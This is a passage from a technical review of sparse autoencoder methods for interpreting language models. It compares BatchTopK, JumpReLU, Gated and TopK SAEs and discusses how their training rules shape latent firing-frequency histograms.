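The first sum is positive, so the covariances must sum to a negative number, close to −k if most latents are rare. If rare latents fired independently with a mean L0 of 32, the number active per token would have a standard deviation of about 5.7. TopK removes that variation, so on balance, when one latent fires, others are less likely to fire. A frequency histogram doesn't show this because it counts each latent separately.

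### BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues trained their BatchTopK SAEs on batches of 4,096 tokens. With k = 32 and 12,288 latents, the rule keeps 131,072 of about 50 million pre-activations per batch, or the top 0.26%. The cut-off should barely change between batches that large, so nearly the same threshold already applies to every latent on every token during training.

Researchers still usually replace the batch rule with a single global threshold after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, includes this step in its definition of BatchTopK, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it trains.

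However, the threshold does not guarantee an average of exactly k. In tests by Stępień and colleagues, the measured mean L0 was 151 for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with k = 160, and 153 for those on the image model CLIP with k = 140. The CLIP SAEs were trained and tested on different image collections, which made their L0 less likely to match k. The mean of the frequency histogram shifts by the same percentage as L0, down 6% for Gemma and up 9% for CLIP, so it is more accurate to calculate a BatchTopK SAE's mean from the measured L0 than from k.

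Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active latents per token for BatchTopK on GPT-2 small. The number ranges from one to more than 80, with a small separate peak at the low end that they attribute to the marker at the start of each text. They present this peak as an example of BatchTopK's advantage, because the marker contains little information.

The marker can't explain much of the improvement, though, because it is only one token in 128. If k is 32 and the marker activates one latent, the other 127 tokens gain 31 firings, an average of about a quarter of a latent each. Most of the improvement has to come from differences between ordinary tokens.

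### How much does a flexible count help?

Bussmann and colleagues found that, with an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK reconstructed GPT-2 small's activations better than TopK at most SAE sizes tested, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents. Replacing the original activations with BatchTopK's reconstructions also degraded the language model's predictions less than using TopK's did. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK outperformed TopK at averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents per token.

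Later results on Gemma-2-2B are closer to a tie. Stępień and colleagues report these shares of explained variance for SAEs with 16,384 latents:

| k | TopK | BatchTopK | BatchTopK's measured L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 19.5 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 38.3 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 75.6 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 150.6 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 302.3 |

BatchTopK reaches its scores with 3% to 6% fewer active latents than TopK, so comparing scores alone slightly understates its performance. On CLIP, the same comparison overstates it. BatchTopK explained 94.3% of the variance at k = 140, compared with 93.3% for TopK, but used 9% more latents.

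A token with more active latents doesn't necessarily contain more concepts. Suppose two activation vectors point in the same direction and one is twice as long. The longer vector's pre-activations are about twice as high (ignoring offsets), so BatchTopK assigns it more latents, whereas TopK selects roughly the same ones for both. Gao and colleagues scale all activation vectors to the same length before training, which removes this effect.

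Stępień and colleagues similarly object that BatchTopK's variation in counts is "largely incidental", because several high activations on one token may be redundant. Their SoftSAE instead trains a small network to predict the right count for each input, up to a maximum of 2k, with a penalty when the average count exceeds k. After training, the SAE applies ordinary TopK with the predicted count. On images, the predictions look sensible. A single bird against a plain background gets a low count, while a cluttered scene or an image containing text gets a high one.

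But predicting the counts didn't improve reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B. At k = 40, SoftSAE explained 84.6% of the variance with 36.7 active latents, while BatchTopK explained 85.7% with 38.3. Part of the gap comes from SoftSAE's lower count, and its training procedure is also more complicated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the counts. It does suggest that allocating them more carefully wouldn't improve reconstruction much, at least on this layer.

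### One threshold for every latent

With a global threshold, whether a value of 3 is kept doesn't depend on which latent it comes from. This is reasonable if the only goal is reconstruction, because dropping the smallest values adds the least squared error when latents are isolated. In the one-latent calculation for an L0 penalty, a global threshold θ is equivalent to using λ = θ² for every latent.

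Ayonrinde developed an almost identical rule, called Mutual Choice, at about the same time. It assumes that the largest pre-activations probably contribute most to the reconstruction, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. This assumption can fail because directions overlap, so two large pre-activations may partly duplicate each other.

The rule can leave a common but weak concept out of the histogram. In a hypothetical example, one concept is present on 20% of tokens with strength 0.8, and another on 0.1% of tokens with strength 5. Leaving out the first adds 0.128 to the average squared error (0.2 × 0.64), and leaving out the second adds only 0.025 (0.001 × 25). But representing the first takes 200 times as many firings, and each one removes only 0.64 of squared error, compared with 25 for the second. With a threshold of 1, the SAE represents the second concept but not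 the first, so a concept present on a fifth of all tokens is missing from the histogram.

Training can partly compensate by adjusting the encoder offsets. Adding 0.3 to the first latent's offset raises its pre-activation from 0.8 to 1.1, so it fires. But its activation value also becomes 1.1, which is too high, and other weights have to correct for it. The plain ReLU has the same problem in reverse, because its offset also affects both when the latent fires and how strongly.

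Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found signs of such compensation in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The encoder offsets varied much more between latents under BatchTopK than under JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. They expect this is because BatchTopK's cut-off gets no gradient of its own, so training can't coordinate it with the encoder. They also suspect that a single cut-off can make some latents fire too often and others too rarely in the same SAE. Their indirect evidence is that, at a mean L0 of 750, most activations had unusually small components along the decoder directions, but a separate group had very large ones.

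### The activation lottery

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, make a stronger criticism. They argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly crowd out latents with lower, steadier and more informative values. (The four-token example went the other way: the steady latent did well under BatchTopK because its values happened to be above the cut-off.)

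Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, adds a step before the batch rule. It scores each latent by its pre-activations across the batch, keeps only the k × ℓ highest-scoring latents, and applies BatchTopK to those. If ℓ is large enough to keep every latent, the method is the same as BatchTopK. They tried four scores: the L2 norm of a latent's pre-activations (the square root of the sum of their squares), the square of that norm, an entropy measure, and random selection as a baseline.

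On one layer of Pythia-160M, the norm-based scores produced two to three times as many latents above the 10% cut-off as BatchTopK did. Oozeer and colleagues take this to mean that BatchTopK underuses dense latents, but the limit on how many latents Sampled-SAE admits could produce the same result. A batch of n tokens has n × k firings, and Sampled-SAE divides them among only k × ℓ latents, so each admitted latent fires on 1/ℓ of the batch's tokens on average. At ℓ = 5, one of the settings with the best results, that is 20%. Unless the admitted latents change a lot between batches, many of them must be dense, whatever the activations contain.

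It is also doubtful that the norm favours steady latents. A latent firing at 10 on half of the samples has a mean square of 50, while one firing at 100 on 5% of them has a mean square of 500, so the rarer, stronger latent scores higher, contrary to the paper's claim. Squaring the norm doesn't change the ranking, so the norm and its square, two of the four scores, select the same latents from any batch.

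The other results are mixed. With ℓ = 5 and a norm-based score, Sampled-SAE left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK. Simple classifiers that used five latents to detect a concept were right 85% of the time with Sampled-SAE and 80% with BatchTopK. With ten latents, they were right 86% of the time with Sampled-SAE and 88% with BatchTopK. BatchTopK latents were also more similar across training runs with different random starts.

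Artificial data would allow a more direct test, and Oozeer and colleagues built a dataset with rare and frequent features, some strong and some weak. BatchTopK explained about 99% of its variance. Sampled-SAE did substantially worse, and Oozeer and colleagues were still investigating why, so they had not compared which features each method recovers. It remains plausible that a global threshold excludes some weak but informative latents. They have not shown how often this happens, and they report finding no evidence that the denser latents are more interpretable.

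### Changing the rule after training

A threshold often replaces TopK or BatchTopK after training, so it matters whether an SAE still works under a rule it was not trained with. Gao and colleagues tested this on TopK SAEs by changing the number of active latents, either with a different k or with a fixed threshold. Below the L0 used in training, both methods gave the same reconstruction error. Above it, the fixed threshold gave higher error than raising k, though raising k also increased the error substantially after a slight initial drop.

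Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. During training, a pre-activation that ranks below the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't ensure that adding it would help. A fixed threshold lets some tokens use more than k latents, and this happens more often as the average number of active latents rises.

Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains on two counts at once. Writing L(k) for the reconstruction error with k active latents, the loss is

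L(k) + L(4k)/8

The second term also trains the latents ranked between k and 4k. With this loss, TopK and a fixed threshold gave nearly the same error at every L0 tested, but reconstruction was slightly worse at k itself.

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B at k = 64, then replaced the top-k selection with a fixed threshold that kept an average of 64 latents active per token. The TopK SAE's explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511, while the BatchTopK SAE's rose by 0.0013. This fits the idea that BatchTopK already behaves much like a fixed threshold during training.

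Balagansky and colleagues don't consider the drop for TopK significant, and He and colleagues found a negligible drop when they made the same switch on 32 TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Still, a drop of 0.0066 is more than twice the largest gap between TopK and BatchTopK in the table above. The table covers the same layer of the same model, but its SAEs are narrower. The result of comparing the two methods could therefore depend on which rule the evaluation uses.

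Lowering the number of active latents, k, after training has a clearer effect on the histogram. Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs at k = 128 and then reduced k to 64 and 32. They compared TopK and BatchTopK with their own HierarchicalTopK, which averages the reconstruction error over every k from 1 to 128. At k = 128, all three had similar numbers of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. As k fell, such latents became much more common under TopK and BatchTopK than under HierarchicalTopK, even though the mean firing frequency was the same for all three. This is probably because ordinary TopK training leaves many latents that usually rank between 33rd and 128th, and these almost never fire when only the top 32 are kept.

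## How does JumpReLU set a separate firing threshold for each latent?

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent along with its weights, whereas a BatchTopK SAE usually gets a single threshold for all its latents after training. A latent's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, so the histogram of firing frequencies depends on the learned thresholds.

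### The activation function and its loss

For a pre-activation z and a threshold θ > 0,

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The output jumps from zero to θ at the threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train SAEs with this function to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ H(zᵢ − θᵢ)

Here H is the step function, which equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The sum counts the latents active on the token, so the second term is an L0 penalty.

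Ordinary gradient descent can't train the thresholds on this loss. If θᵢ rises slightly, the loss on a given token doesn't change unless that token's pre-activation lies between the old threshold and the new one. The gradient with respect to θᵢ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show whether the threshold should go up or down.

The penalty has no slope with respect to the encoder weights either, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't correct for this. They train the encoder and decoder only to reconstruct the activations, as in a TopK SAE, and the penalty changes only the thresholds.

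### Estimating the missing gradient

The average loss over many tokens has a slope with respect to the threshold. Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000 tokens, raising a latent's threshold from 1.00 to 1.01 removes five firings, each of which had reduced the squared error by 0.8. With λ = 1, the total error rises by 4 and the total penalty falls by 5, so the higher threshold is better.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the general formula:

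slope of the expected loss in θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) ρᵢ(θᵢ)

Iᵢ = 2θᵢdᵢ · (x − x̂)

Iᵢ is the squared error that a firing right at the threshold removes, and E[Iᵢ | zᵢ = θᵢ] is the average of Iᵢ over tokens where the latent's pre-activation equals the threshold. ρᵢ(θᵢ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many firings a small change in the threshold would add or remove. (The paper's symbols for zᵢ and ρᵢ are πᵢ and pᵢ.) Iᵢ is exact only if x̂ includes half of the latent's contribution, as it does at the threshold when H(0) is set to ½.

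In the example, the average of Iᵢ is 0.8. The density is 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05, because 0.05% of tokens fall in an interval of width 0.01. The slope is therefore (0.8 − 1) × 0.05 = −0.01, and raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.0001, or 1 in total over 10,000 tokens.

A training batch contains almost no pre-activations exactly equal to the threshold, so the method uses those inside a narrow window of width ε around it. For a batch of n tokens, the estimate is

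(1 / nε) × the sum of (Iᵢ − λ) over tokens with zᵢ within ε/2 of θᵢ

Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. In code, it is a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the true step, but the gradient calculation uses a substitute for the step's slope. Inside the window, the substitute slope with respect to θ is −1/ε for H and −θ/ε for JumpReLU. Outside the window, both are zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that these two slopes produce exactly the estimate above. Using a smoother window, such as a Gaussian, made little difference to their results.

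The width of the window, ε, matters more. In *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain that if ε is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds may fail to train, and the SAE doesn't become sparse. If ε is too large, the estimates are biased, and the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less well. They use ε = 0.001 for activation vectors with an average squared length of one.

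Few tokens fall into a window that narrow. For example, a hypothetical latent might have 1% of its pre-activations spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and a threshold in that range. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, it would have an average of 0.14 pre-activations inside the window, or one in about seven batches. A latent with a hundredth of that density would have one in about 700 batches. Training therefore probably sets thresholds less precisely for rare latents than for common ones, which would add some random spread to the left side of the histogram. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not measure this.

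### Where a threshold comes to rest

The formula also implies that a threshold stops moving when firings at the threshold reduce squared error by λ on average. If they reduce it by more, the slope is positive, so gradient descent lowers the threshold and the latent fires more often. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises.

The latent's firing frequency is then the share of its pre-activation distribution above that point:

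pᵢ = P(zᵢ > θᵢ)

The data and λ jointly determine this number. The activations and the learned encoder direction determine the distribution and how much error each firing removes, while λ determines how much error a firing has to remove. Firing frequency doesn't affect this balance, so the same condition applies at the threshold whether a latent fires on 30% of tokens or 0.001%.

For an isolated latent with a unit-length direction and an accurate pre-activation, firing at the threshold reduces squared error by θ², so the balance point is θ = √λ, as in hard thresholding. Every latent then has the same threshold, so JumpReLU has no advantage over BatchTopK's global threshold. The weak but common concept from the BatchTopK example, present on a fifth of tokens with strength 0.8, would still be missing at λ = 1.

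Thresholds differ between latents when their pre-activations are not equally reliable. Suppose that on tokens at the threshold, only a share c of the pre-activation corresponds to something that still needs reconstructing. The rest could be interference from other directions, or something that other latents have already reconstructed. A firing then removes (2c − 1)θ² instead of θ², and the balance point becomes

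θ = √(λ / (2c − 1))

With λ = 1, the threshold is 1 for c = 1, 1.41 for c = 0.75 and 2.24 for c = 0.6. At c = 0.5 or below, firing doesn't reduce the error, and the threshold keeps rising until it reaches more reliable pre-activations. A noisy latent therefore gets a higher threshold and fires less often than a clean one, without the shrinkage that a lower bias would cause in a plain ReLU.

The density ρᵢ doesn't affect the balance point, but it can stop a threshold from reaching it. If a latent's pre-activations form two separate clusters, the slope is zero throughout the gap between them, so the threshold can stay anywhere in the gap. The latent's frequency is the same wherever it stays. The problem is more serious when all of a latent's pre-activations lie below the window. Its threshold gets no gradient either, so the latent tends to stay dead, like a dead ReLU latent, unless the loss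 has an extra term.

### Aiming at a chosen mean L0

With a fixed λ, researchers find out the mean L0 only by training the SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also propose a penalty with a target L*:

λ (L0/L* − 1)²

The same straight-through estimator can train it. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with λ = 1, the SAEs ended up close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as SAEs with the ordinary penalty.

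McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a rescaled version for SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, with targets from 10 to 150 active latents:

λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

One more firing changes this penalty by about 4λ(L0 − L*)/L*, which is zero at the target L* and negative below it. An extra firing usually still removes some error, and only an increase in the penalty can balance that, so L0 should settle somewhat above the target.

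*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses the input of each MLP block in a language model to predict the outputs of that block and all later ones. L0 stalled at 452 against a target of 360, and the paper explains the gap in the same way. With λ = 5, the penalty for an extra firing was about 5.1 at that point. If the benefit of an extra firing stayed the same, getting within 1% of the target would take a λ about 25 times as large.

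A much larger λ can kill many latents, however. Zhuo and colleagues found that this happens when the number of active latents falls too fast, so they had to tune λ over repeated runs. Even then, 41.2% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, compared with 3.2% for their own method, a form of TopK that selects across all layers at once. Dividing the mean L0 by the number of live latents shows that live latents fired about twice as often on average with JumpReLU as with their method. If the same share of latents had died in both, only about a quarter of that difference would remain.

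The squared penalty may also make JumpReLU behave more like TopK. Both formulas apply the square to each token's count of active latents, so the average penalty over tokens includes the variance of the count as well as the distance between mean L0 and the target. Minimising it favours similar counts on all tokens, which removes some of the flexibility that thresholds provide. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring would avoid this effect.

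Noise can push L0 below the target too. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 ended at 122 and 203 active latents at the two highest levels of added noise, and overshot the target by 30% at a lower level. The paper attributes the shortfall to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty can lower the thresholds. *SynthSAEBench* instead adjusts the coefficient of the ordinary L0 penalty during training until L0 reaches the target. This should avoid the stall, because the penalty on each firing doesn't vanish at the target.

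### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs. It keeps the activation function and the window, but changes most of the rest:

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty per latent | λ if it fires | λ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) |
| What the penalty trains | thresholds | all parameters |
| Extra loss on latents that do not fire | none | yes |
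| λ reaches its final value | after 10,000 steps | at the end of training |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Average length of activation vectors | about 1 | √(number of entries) |

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. As in Anthropic's L1 penalty, the factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by rescaling. With u for the weighted activation fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the penalty behaves as follows, in units of λ:

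| u | tanh(4u) | L1 penalty with the same initial slope | L0 penalty | Slope of tanh(4u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 20 | 1 | 0.000 |

For latent activations up to about 0.1, the penalty is almost the same as L1 and grows with the activation. Above about 0.5, it is almost the same as L0, so it barely depends on the activation and causes almost no shrinkage. Most firings probably fall in this L0-like range. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so Anthropic's scaling would give them an average length of 48. If 100 equally strong latents with perpendicular directions reconstructed such a vector, each would have an activation of 4.8, well above 0.5.

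Because tanh has a slope, the penalty can also train the encoder, its offsets and the lengths of the decoder directions. It can therefore remove a weak firing by changing the latent's pre-activation, whereas in the original recipe it can only raise the threshold. The thresholds' sparsity gradient now depends on the activation value through the slope of tanh, so the original balance rule no longer holds exactly, and the thresholds need not settle where one more firing improves reconstruction by exactly λ. Anthropic does not derive a new balance point.

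The extra loss, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies to latents that don't fire on a token:

λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − zᵢ)‖dᵢ‖, with λ_P = 0.000003

The loss's gradient raises the latent's pre-activation zᵢ and lowers its threshold, bringing it closer to firing. Anthropic's formula uses fᵢ instead of zᵢ. Since fᵢ is zero for a latent that doesn't fire, that version could lower the threshold but would give the encoder no gradient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the pre-activation, as does *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders. The coefficient is tiny because the loss acts on so many tokens. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, the loss applies to the other 9,999.

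Anthropic also sets each latent's encoder bias before training so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/M of tokens, where M is the width of the SAE, so about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start. The coefficient λ starts at zero and rises linearly throughout training to around 10 to 20.

### Which end of the histogram each part affects

Anthropic did not test most of these choices separately and published no frequency histograms for them, so their effects on the histogram must mostly be inferred.

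The tanh penalty should mainly affect the right end. For the invented latent that fires on 20% of tokens with a value of 20, the penalty is 0.2λ, the same as under L0 and a twentieth of the L1 penalty. Tanh therefore does as little as L0 to discourage latents that fire both often and strongly. If the value is only 0.1, the penalty is 0.076λ, less than half of the L0 penalty. On its own, this smaller penalty would discourage faint, frequent firings less than L0 does. However, the penalty's slope is steepest for these firings, and the encoder now receives its gradient, so training may remove many of them anyway. We would have to measure which effect is stronger.

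The pre-act loss should affect the low-frequency end of the firing-rate distribution by reviving dead latents. Anthropic calls it extremely helpful for this but gives no figures. AuxK acts only on dead latents, but the pre-act loss acts whenever a latent doesn't fire, even if firing wouldn't reduce the error. It may therefore slightly raise the frequency of rare but healthy latents, and a latent it revives may at first fire on tokens where it isn't useful. It doesn't guarantee that latents survive, since Zhuo and colleagues used it with the target-L0 penalty in the transcoder that had 41.2% dead latents.

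The initial offsets give every latent the same firing frequency. This frequency is 7.6% in an SAE with 131,072 latents and 31% in one with 32,768, which is high enough for every latent in the smaller SAE to count as dense. To reach a mean L0 of 100, the average latent must then fire 99% less often. The histogram begins as a single spike, and all of its final spread develops during training. The starting point probably matters most for the low-frequency end, because no latent begins dead. Anthropic believes this initialization is important for avoiding dead latents.

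Gradually raising λ during training shifts the whole histogram to the left, so a histogram taken halfway through a run has a higher mean than the final one. The gradual increase probably also keeps more latents alive, since Zhuo and colleagues saw latents die when sparsity changed too quickly.

### Training the two recipes in practice

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the original recipe's default settings transferred quite reliably to other models and layers, and that few latents died even without an auxiliary loss. But they trained the SAEs in their main comparison on 8 billion tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion.

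*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens library, recommends training on at least 2 billion tokens with the original loss. With less training, L0 can hardly fall at all, and a larger λ can seem to have no effect until about a billion tokens have passed. If L0 is still not falling by the end of training, the guide recommends a wider window and possibly a higher initial threshold.

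Part of the reason may be how slowly thresholds can move. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of each threshold, starting from a threshold of 0.001. They use Adam, which on average moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, here 0.00007. A hundredfold rise in a threshold therefore takes at least 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens, even if every step goes in the same direction. At the start of training, about half of all latents fire on each token, assuming their pre-activations are roughly symmetric around zero. Raising λ doesn't speed up the thresholds much, because Adam largely cancels the overall size of a gradient.

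Anthropic's recipe works in shorter runs, and L0 responds to the coefficient much as it does with an L1 penalty. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the recipe to train transcoders on only 400 million tokens, with a pre-act loss ten times as strong as Anthropic's. At the stated learning rate and batch size, the logarithm of a threshold could move by about 2.4 in such a run, so a threshold could rise at most about elevenfold. This suggests that much of the sparsity comes from changes to the encoder and its offsets, in which case the final firing frequencies reflect these changes as well as the learned thresholds.

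On artificial data, however, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the SAE's L0 stayed near the true L0 over a wide range of coefficients. They consider this a strength of Anthropic's method, but it also means that changing λ may barely move the mean of the histogram.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tanh penalty, because Anthropic also used a wider window. Relative to the length of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors, that window is about 40 times as wide as the original one, so many more tokens contribute to each threshold's gradient. *SynthSAEBench* used the original procedure on artificial data, with the initial threshold and the window width both set to 1.0, and reports good results with few dead latents. A wider window may therefore solve part of the problem without a new penalty.

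Anthropic's recipe also has more settings to choose, and its published description can be read in more than one way. As published, the recipe initializes the logarithm of each threshold to 0.1, which would make the threshold itself about 1.1, whereas the SAELens version initializes the threshold to 0.1. Two SAEs trained with "Anthropic's recipe" may differ in their initial thresholds and in the form of the pre-act loss, and both differences could affect how many latents rarely fire.

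## What do side-by-side comparisons of firing rates show?

The way each sparsity rule works suggests how its histogram of firing rates should look, but training can cancel or exaggerate the differences between rules. To measure the actual differences, researchers have to train SAEs with different rules on the same activations and count firings on the same text, which few papers do. The most detailed comparison is still the one Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in 2024 when they introduced JumpReLU SAEs. It covers JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, but not BatchTopK or plain L1.

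### The Gemma 2 9B comparison

All the SAEs in this comparison have about 131,000 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens of activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. The frequency results are for the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31, with several SAEs of each type at different sparsity levels. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted firings over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

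The SAEs differ in more than their activation functions:

| SAE | What keeps latents off | What revives dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | L0 penalty, which trains only the thresholds | nothing |
| TopK | only the k largest pre-activations survive | AuxK |
| Gated, original loss | L1 penalty on gate values | resampling |
| Gated, modified loss | L1 penalty on gate values times decoder lengths | nothing |

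For each SAE, they plotted the share of latents that fire very often against how much the language model's prediction loss rose when its activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstructions.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents with firing rates above 10% than Gated SAEs did, although the share fell close to zero for the sparsest SAEs. At a 1% cut-off, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with high L0 and low prediction loss. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many frequent latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer, at every layer and at both cut-offs.

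At the other end of the histogram, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had few dead latents. The original Gated loss left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20 despite resampling. The remaining latents must then fire 67% more often on average than if none were dead to reach the same L0, which shifts them to the right in the histogram. The modified Gated loss made resampling unnecessary.

### How much do the dense latents contribute?

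In every SAE, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most about 78, fired on more than 10% of tokens. In an SAE with 78 such latents, they would supply at least 7.8 firings per token on average. Since all these SAEs have an L0 below 100, that would be more than 7.8% of all firings.

The true share could be much larger. Sun and colleagues describe dense latents in earlier work as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens. If 78 latents fired on a quarter of tokens on average, they would account for 19.5 firings per token, about a fifth of the total. But 0.06% is an upper limit across all the SAEs, and the sparsest ones have almost no dense latents.

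Even 78 dense latents might not be surprising. If the logarithm of firing frequency were exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an SAE with this width and an L0 of 100 would have about 70 latents above 10%. With a standard deviation of only a factor of three, it would have practically none. Counting latents above 10% therefore can't show whether the dense latents are a separate group or just the tail of a wide histogram.

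### Histograms at equal L0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also plotted histograms of firing rates for one SAE of each type, all with an L0 of about 70. The JumpReLU and TopK histograms have a small separate bump at the high-frequency end. The Gated histogram lacks this bump, but only it has a shoulder between 1% and 10%. The vertical axis is logarithmic because a bump of a few dozen latents would otherwise be invisible next to more than 100,000 others.

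The bump and the shoulder are connected because the firing frequencies in each SAE have to sum to about 70. If the Gated SAE gets fewer firings from dense latents, it must get more from the rest. Ten latents that each fire on 40% of tokens contribute an average of four firings per token, and so do 100 latents that each fire on 4%, so a Gated SAE can have fewer latents above 10% and more above 1%.

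Gated SAEs reconstruct less well than JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, so in the plots against prediction loss, a Gated SAE has a higher L0, and therefore a higher mean firing frequency, than a JumpReLU SAE with the same loss. That should give it more latents above any cut-off. Gated SAEs still had fewer above 10%, which makes that result more convincing. The result at 1% is weaker, since a higher L0 could explain some of the extra latents. In the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, raising L0 from 70 to 85 would increase the number of latents above 1% by about a quarter. But the shoulder also appears in the equal-L0 histograms, so L0 can't be the whole explanation.

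### What should a comparison hold equal?

Matching SAEs on L0 is better for comparing histogram shapes, because SAEs of equal width then have the same mean firing frequency. Matching on prediction loss is more useful for choosing between SAEs that serve the same purpose, but it mixes two effects. A method's histogram may differ because the method distributes firings differently or because it needs more firings to reach the same loss.

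SAEs of equal width can have different numbers of live latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are live. For that SAE, a histogram that omits latents that never fired, as the Gemma 2 9B histograms do, could show a mean firing rate almost three times L0 divided by width.

The most suitable L0 may also differ between methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and measured how much their decoder directions overlap, which they use as a sign of a badly chosen L0. The overlap was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The two types behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU did much better in tests that used a few latents to detect a concept. Comparing histograms at a single L0 could therefore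 miss differences that appear at other L0s.

The 2024 comparison is also limited because all its frequency results come from one language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report very similar preliminary results on the Pythia models, but only for reconstruction and interpretability.

Their interpretability study is also weak evidence about the latents that differ most between the methods. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs, and the three types of SAE were about equally interpretable. But if fewer than 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 405 has at most about a one-in-five chance of including one. When the researchers looked at JumpReLU latents that fire very often, they found them less interpretable than others, though their interpretability improved in sparser SAEs.

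### An earlier comparison from Anthropic

Cunningham and Conerly compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite it as finding that TopK SAEs tend to have more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, and that these latents tend to be less interpretable when L0 is high. Neither finding shows whether standard L1 SAEs have more or fewer high-frequency latents than the other two.

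Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Still, two research groups found the same difference between TopK and Gated SAEs, so one group's code is unlikely to explain it.

### Training on several values of k

In a cleaner test of how the loss affects the histogram, Balagansky and colleagues compared the firing frequencies of a standard SAE trained at k = 128 with those of a HierarchicalTopK SAE, whose loss averages over every k up to 128. Both SAEs had 65,536 latents and used the same activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

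Averaging over k skewed the histogram towards lower frequencies and gave more latents high activation values. Balagansky and colleagues suggest this is because the SAE has to reconstruct the activations well even when k = 1. The strongest latent on a token contributes to all 128 reconstructions in the average, while the 128th contributes to only one. Training therefore favours latents whose directions closely match particular activation vectors, and such specific latents are likely to fire strongly but rarely.

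Both SAEs have the same mean firing frequency, about 0.002, so if many latents fire less often, others must fire more. For example, if half of the latents each fired on 0.05 percentage points fewer tokens, the other half would have to fire about 16 more times per token in total. The paper doesn't count dense latents, so it is unclear whether the extra firings come from a few very frequent latents or many moderately frequent ones. At k = 128, the two SAEs had similar numbers of latents that almost never fire, so the shift must mostly involve latents that fire more often than that.

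This comparison covers only a single layer of one language model, but it avoids much of the confusion in the Gemma 2 9B results. Neither SAE has a sparsity penalty, and both have the same number of active latents per token. Their histograms still differ because of what the loss trains them to reconstruct.

### No matched histogram for all four rules

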